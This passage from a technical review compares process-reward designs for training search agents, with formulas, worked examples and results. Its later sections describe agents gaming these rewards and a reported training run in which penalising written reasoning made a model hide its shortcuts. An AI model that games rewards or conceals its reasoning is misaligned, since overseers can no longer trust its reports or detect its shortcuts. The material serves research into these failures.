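| Flawed attempts | 23.36% | 14.60% | 6.96% |
| Retrieved text contains the answer | 59.5% | 62.55% | 64.5% |
| Exact match | 36.0% | 29.2% | 40.3% |

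Nearly half of the fall in flawed attempts came in the second stage, when the model was trained with an ordinary outcome reward. The same reward had left flaws in almost a quarter of attempts when training started from the base model, but it removed half of the remaining flaws when training started from a better searcher. This fits the earlier finding that what a model first imitates affects what it learns from outcome training.

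Separating the stages seems to help a little. Average exact match across seven question sets was 33.6% for Search-R1, 35.0% for a single stage that weighted retrieval and correctness equally, and 36.3% for DeSA. Subtracting 0.2 from the first-stage reward for each flawed attempt lowered DeSA's average to 34.7%, perhaps because the penalty reduced exploration. Differences this small could be partly due to chance.

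The first-stage reward measures whether the agent retrieves the correct answer, but not whether it can recognise it. In the two-town example, a search for the singer's birthplace supports the correct town 90% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.90. If the agent instead runs two confirmatory queries, one combining the singer's name with town A and the other with town B, the results will include support for the correct town at least 95% of the time, so the expected reward is higher. But the agent usually finds support for both towns, and its accuracy rises only from 70% to about 71%, compared with 90% after the birthplace search. The second stage has to teach the agent to prefer the more informative query.

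### A bonus for searches that were needed

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, judged each step of a trajectory by whether the agent was right to search. Several of them had also written *Search Wisely*, which measured needless and missing searches. Their reward is

*R* = 0.8 × answer + 0.2 × format + 0.4 × answer × format × (share of good steps)

Here "answer" is 1 if the response contains the reference answer, and "format" is 1 if the trajectory consists of clearly marked steps. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2. A correct answer in the right format earns between 1 and 1.4, depending on the share of good steps. For example, it earns 1.3 if three of four steps are good. The agent gets the bonus for good steps only if its answer is correct.

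To check a step that includes a search, the software asks the model the search query as a separate question, without search results. If GPT-4.1 mini judges that the model's reply means the same as the step's original conclusion, the search counts as unnecessary. For a step without a search, GPT-5 mini checks whether the reasoning and conclusion are correct. If they are not, the step counts as a missing search.

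The table shows how each half of the bonus affected a 3-billion-parameter model. The last two columns are shares of the steps with and without a search.

| Bonus depends on | Accuracy | Needless searches | Missing searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no bonus) | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Needless searches only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Missing searches only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

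Most of the gain in accuracy came from discouraging the model from skipping searches it needed. Discouraging only needless searches made it less likely to search, much as fixed penalties did in the SAAS experiments. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the full bonus raised accuracy from 61.2% to 67.2%, while needless searches fell from 5.2% to 2.3% and skipped searches from 43.3% to 32.6%. The much larger fall in needless searches highlighted in the paper, from over 27% to 2.3%, is measured against agents from earlier work.

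The evidence that HiPRAG makes agents search less overall is mixed. Wu and colleagues report 1.75 searches per question for their 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 2.45 for Search-R1. But in the SAAS paper, Tang and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter versions and found that HiPRAG ran more searches than Search-R1 and searched on every question the model could have answered from memory.

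The bonus can also discourage useful checks, because a search that confirms what the model remembered counts as needless. Suppose the agent in the two-town example remembers town A, with a 70% chance of being right, and answers in a single step. If it relies on memory, its expected reward is

0.7 × 1.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.04

If it runs the check that is right 90% of the time, it will confirm A correctly with probability 0.63 and earn no bonus. It will correct its memory with probability 0.27 and earn the full bonus. The expected reward is then

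0.63 × 1 + 0.27 × 1.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.03

The agent's expected reward is slightly higher if it skips the check, even though the check would raise its accuracy by 20 points. The problem shrinks in longer trajectories, where each step has less effect on the bonus. If the trajectory has one other step and that step is good, running the check gives the higher expected reward, 1.15 compared with 1.04.

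### Support for every part of the question

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) introduces citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR), which reward an agent for supporting every link between the question and its answer. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts and replaces unknown people, places and things with placeholders. The fragrance question would give two facts: an unknown singer is behind Curious, and that singer was born in an unknown town.

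After each attempt, a fact counts only if it passes three checks:

- The final response names everything the placeholders stand for.
- The pages cited in the response support the fact.
- The fact connects to the final answer, directly or through other supported facts.

The supported share is the number of facts that pass divided by the number of facts in the question. The reward is

*R* = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (supported share / highest supported share in the group)

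A wrong answer earns 0, a correct answer with no support earns 0.7, and the best-supported correct answer can earn 1.

Even a weight of 0.3 can have a large effect. When all eight attempts at a question are correct, exact match gives the model no training signal. If one of them supports every fact and the other seven support none, CaRR gives the supported attempt an advantage of +2.65. A lone correct attempt among eight would get the same advantage under exact match, because GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards.

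Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, after the models had first imitated 832 trajectories from a stronger model. The table gives the larger model's average accuracy on four difficult benchmarks. Training limited each trajectory to about 64,000 tokens, and the last column shows the results when the limit was doubled for testing.

| Training of the 30-billion-parameter model | Training limit | Double the limit |
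|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 29.3% | 37.6% |
| Plus outcome reward | 35.6% | 37.0% |
| Plus outcome reward and CaRR | 38.2% | 43.0% |

The outcome reward helped within the training limit, but the model gained little from being allowed to search beyond it. With the outcome reward alone, the number of tool calls also fell later in training, while with CaRR it kept rising after an early dip. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the outcome reward taught the agent to take shortcuts.

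One of their examples shows such a shortcut. A long question asks which body took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. It identifies the road through a chain of clues that runs from a charity supporting three health organisations to a hospital, a city, a bus station and a highway. The agent trained only on correctness identified the road and gave the right answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, but considered Ottawa and St. Paul as possibilities for the city. The CaRR agent established that the city was Kingston, Ontario, and cited a source for each link. It took 41 rounds, compared with 21 for the other agent.

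A comparison on BrowseComp questions that all the agents solved gives more systematic evidence. Each question contained about ten facts. The imitation-trained model supported 4.5 of them on average, the model with outcome training 4.0, and the CaRR model 5.2. Outcome training therefore slightly weakened the support for correct answers. CaRR more than reversed this, but still left about half of the facts without full support. The comparison somewhat favours CaRR, because its scoring is similar to what CaRR rewarded in training.

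Checking every part of a question can expose a wrong guess. One BrowseComp question asked for the nationality of a journalist who researched a novel with a spy's help. The agent rewarded only for correct answers settled on the American journalist David Ignatius without identifying the spy. The CaRR agent identified the Soviet spy Nadezhda Ulanovskaya and then the journalist Godfrey Blunden, whose nationality, Australian, was the correct answer.

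But CaRR can also encourage an agent to treat evidence as support when it doesn't match the question. In the question, the spy's husband blew his cover to a group of foreign officers, but the agent's source describes a meeting with an old acquaintance. The agent noticed the mismatch, wrote "but we can cite that" and moved on. Its answer was right, but an agent that did the same with a wrong answer might dismiss the clue that should have changed its mind.

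### Facts that accompany success

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a list of facts. After a search, it can add short statements such as "Curious – launched by – Britney Spears" to the list. It then sees only the question, the stored facts and the most recent search result, so anything it doesn't store is lost after the next search.

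The training software estimates how useful each fact is by comparing six attempts at the same question. It groups facts that mean the same thing and calculates

*P* = (*S* + 0.5) / (*N* + 1)

where *N* is the number of attempts that stored the fact and *S* is the number of those that succeeded. The fact's value *V* is *P* minus the success rate of all six attempts. The software then adds up the values of the facts stored so far and limits the total to between −1 and 1:

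progress = tanh(sum of *V*)

Each time the agent stores facts, it receives a reward equal to the change in this estimate of progress. One fifth of that reward goes to the search that found the facts. The software also adds the usual advantage for the final answer.

Suppose three of the six attempts at the fragrance question succeed, and those three stored the fact that Britney Spears launched Curious. Then *P* is 3.5/4, or 0.875, and *V* is 0.375. The first time an agent stores this fact, it earns tanh(0.375), or about 0.36. Storing a reworded version earns nothing more, because the software counts each group of equivalent facts only once.

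An agent that answers without storing any facts gets 0 for its answer, even if the answer is correct, so it can't earn this reward by answering from memory and recording nothing. But storing a single fact is enough to avoid the zero, and the reward formula does not check whether that fact came from a search result or from the model's memory.

A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.2% exact match over seven question sets with the fact reward and 40.5% without it. The difference was largest on questions that need several facts, where the scores were 45.8% and 31.4%. Part of the gain comes from fixing a weakness that the list introduces, because the agent has to learn to store facts before they disappear from view. With only an outcome reward, the agent did worse than the ordinary Search-R1 agent, which kept its full history and scored 43.2%.

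The weight of the fact reward also mattered. Average exact match was 47.8% with a weight of 0.3, 51.2% with the chosen weight of 0.5, and 45.2% with 0.7.

The estimate measures how often a fact accompanies success, which doesn't show whether the fact caused it. A fact that corrects a mistake can get a negative value because such facts tend to appear in attempts that made the mistake, and those attempts fail more often. For example, three of the six attempts might first suspect Beyoncé and then store a fact that rules her out. One recovers and answers correctly, while the other two run out of searches. If three of the six attempts succeed overall, the fact's *P* is 1.5/4, or 0.375, and its value is −0.125. The agent loses reward for storing the fact, even if all three attempts would have failed without it.

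The formula also behaves oddly when all six attempts have the same result, giving a fact stored in only one attempt a value of −0.25 if all six succeed and +0.25 if all six fail. The method therefore encourages the agent to store new facts on questions it cannot yet answer, which may help it explore, but discourages extra evidence on questions it always gets right.

### When extra rewards add little

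Rewarding intermediate discoveries does not always help. Zhang and colleagues compared CaRR with E-GRPO, an earlier method that distinguishes near misses from complete failures by giving wrong attempts partial credit for identifying the people, places and things on the way to the answer. With the 30-billion-parameter model, E-GRPO averaged 33.7% within the training limit, below the 35.6% for the outcome reward alone. With twice the limit, E-GRPO was slightly ahead, at 38.4% to 37.0%.

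Partial credit for wrong attempts can harm training. When Zhang and colleagues gave CaRR's support score to every attempt instead of only the correct ones, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 13.3%, below the 14.7% it reached with the outcome reward alone. If all eight attempts fail and one supports more facts than the others, GRPO can give that wrong attempt a large positive advantage.

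Agents can also improve their search without a process reward. *InfoAgent* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 4.7% after imitation learning to 15.3% after reinforcement learning.

Three features of InfoAgent's training may explain why correctness was a useful signal. The model had already imitated 14,000 successful trajectories by OpenAI's o3. The training questions replaced names, dates and numbers with vague descriptions, which made them harder to answer from memory or with a single search. The developers also kept only questions that the model answered correctly in a quarter to three quarters of its attempts, so GRPO usually had both successes and failures to compare.

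In a comparison of shorter or simpler training set-ups, the model scored 10.0% on BrowseComp with the imitation stage and 3.0% without it. Both versions learned to call their tools more often, but the one without imitation repeated the same queries more. An outcome reward seems to refine good search habits more reliably than it creates them.

### Does any reward pay for counter-evidence?

Several process rewards depend on the known answer. The clearest example is the graph-distance reward by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory Rewards*. For each training question, they build a graph of the people, places and things that connect the question to its answer. When the agent first finds an item in the graph, it earns

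2^(−*d*)

where *d* is the number of links between that item and the answer. It can earn the same amount again when it first mentions the item in its reasoning. For the question of where the director of *Inception* was born, the answer, London, is worth 1 and Christopher Nolan is worth 0.5.

Distance to the answer is a reasonable measure of progress. By the fourth step, successful attempts had come within 0.54 links of the answer on average, compared with 2.56 for unsuccessful ones. Agents trained with the reward also outperformed agents trained only on outcomes, on four benchmarks and at two model sizes. But when an agent suspects the wrong director, a page that rules him out earns no reward if he isn't in the graph, even though the agent may need that page to move on.

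Rewards of this kind can still favour counter-evidence when the agent's current answer is wrong, because support for the right answer is also evidence against the agent's own. If the current answer is right, the agent is rewarded for finding more support and gets no credit for checking the alternatives. What an agent learns may therefore depend on how often its guesses are right during training. A model that already remembers most of the answers will mainly earn rewards for confirming them.

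The table compares the designs on the three suspected side effects. It describes what each design rewards, because none of these experiments measured whether agents avoid counter-evidence.

| Reward | Premature answers | Confirmatory search | Avoiding counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeSA, first stage | Pays for searching until the answer appears | Can favour confirmatory queries | Pays for it only if the current answer is wrong |
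| HiPRAG | Lowers the bonus for errors made without a search | Gives no bonus for confirming memory | Pays when a search corrects memory and the final answer is right |
| CaRR | Pays for supporting every part of the question | Pays for support, though a check may fail | Gives no credit for reporting a failed check |
| Fact utility | Gives 0 for answering with no stored facts | Pays for facts common in successful attempts | Can penalise facts that correct a common mistake |
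| Graph distance | Pays for each step towards the answer | Pays for items on the way to the answer | Gives nothing for ruling out answers outside the graph |

HiPRAG comes closest to rewarding the search for counter-evidence. It gives a search a bonus only if the conclusion differs from what the model would have said without searching. But the agent can't know beforehand whether a check will change its answer, and it gets no bonus for a good check that confirms that answer. Proof-of-Use, the method that tampers with retrieved text, rewards an agent for reacting to the evidence but not for seeking evidence against its answer.

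A reward based on the known answer could still credit an agent for ruling out alternatives. Suppose the agent states its confidence in each candidate before and after a search, and its reward is the reduction in its Brier loss. In the two-town example, where the agent starts with 70% confidence in town A, the expected reward is 0.126 for the birthplace search and 0.006 for the query aimed only at finding support for A. If A is correct, evidence against town B would earn a reward because it would raise the agent's confidence in A.

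An agent could exploit this reward too, by understating its initial confidence and getting credit for an improvement that never happened. To prevent this, the developer would need to score the initial statement as well, or estimate the agent's starting confidence from separate attempts without search.

### How agents game process rewards

A process reward gives an agent more ways to score well without doing what the developer wants. In DeSA's first stage, exact match peaked after about 50 training steps and then dropped abruptly, while the share of attempts that retrieved the answer kept rising. The model had learned to earn the retrieval reward at the expense of answering correctly. Wang and colleagues switched to the second stage just before this drop. When they switched later, the model needed much more training to recover.

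Without CaRR's third check, agents learned to exploit another loophole by supporting isolated facts with people or places unrelated to the final answer. Removing the check also lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on BrowseComp from 17.5% to 15.1%. Zhang and colleagues also count at most 20 cited pages, so that an agent can't improve its score by citing everything it has seen.

HiPRAG's bonus depends on the share of good steps, which an agent could raise by adding easy ones. A correct attempt with one good step and one needless search earns a reward of 1.2. Adding four obvious but true statements as separate steps would raise this to 1.33 without improving the search. Wu and colleagues do not report this behavior, but they found that a larger bonus reduced accuracy from 64.1% to 62.5%. They attribute the drop to short, cautious plans that leave out steps needed to fix mistakes.

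Giving the process bonus only when the answer is correct closes many of these loopholes. However, a careful search then earns no bonus if it ends in a wrong answer. On questions that the agent always gets wrong, good and bad searches therefore earn the same reward.

Rewarding or penalising written reasoning carries an additional risk, because a model can change what it writes without changing what it does. "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

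The same could happen with search habits. An agent that loses reward for writing "I already think the answer is Beyoncé, so I'll look for support" might stop writing the sentence but still run the same search. Researchers would find it harder to detect confirmatory search, and a falling count of such sentences would look like progress. Rewards for reasoning that follows from the retrieved text could have a similar effect if they teach the agent to describe a check that did not influence its answer. Rewards based on the agent's queries, the pages it retrieves and how it responds when the evidence changes are harder to satisfy by rewording alone.

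### What do the labels and judges cost?

None of these methods needs people to label each step. They mainly require reference answers, prepared questions, and computation to score attempts.

| Reward | Preparation | Scoring each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| DeSA | Reference answers | Text matching |
| HiPRAG | Reference answers | Extra model answers and two judge models |
| CaRR | Reference answers and a list of facts for each question | A judge that reads the response and the cited pages |
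| Fact utility | Reference answers | Comparison of facts across attempts |
| Graph distance | Reference answers and a checked graph for each question | Matching items to the graph |

DeSA's text matching needs the least computation. Fact utility adds little time, with a training step taking 231.1 seconds compared with 225.2 for standard GRPO. But it needs more memory and depends on having enough attempts to compare. Average exact match was 48.5% with four attempts per question, 51.2% with six and 51.4% with eight.

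HiPRAG's checks took 42 of the 325 seconds in each training step, or about 13%. When Wu and colleagues replaced the two OpenAI models used as judges with open models of 4 billion parameters, accuracy fell only from 64.1% to 63.4%, but missing searches rose from 38.1% to 42.4%. The smaller judges were apparently worse at detecting false statements made without a search.

CaRR probably uses judges the most. Training makes three passes through 2,234 questions, with eight attempts at each question per pass, for a total of about 54,000 attempts. Judging the answer, the named items and the supporting pages separately could require around 160,000 calls to the judge, some with long web pages. Zhang and colleagues do not report the total cost.

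The evidence that these judges are accurate comes from small samples. For CaRR, people reviewed ten trajectories and agreed with the judge on 95.1% of decisions about whether the cited pages supported a fact. For HiPRAG, people reviewed 200 trajectories and found that the two judges were right 98.3% of the time about needless searches and 95.6% about missing ones. Neither review shows how accurate the judges remain once an agent has trained against them for longer. An agent that learns to exploit a judge's errors could make the judge much less accurate, as happened with the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments.
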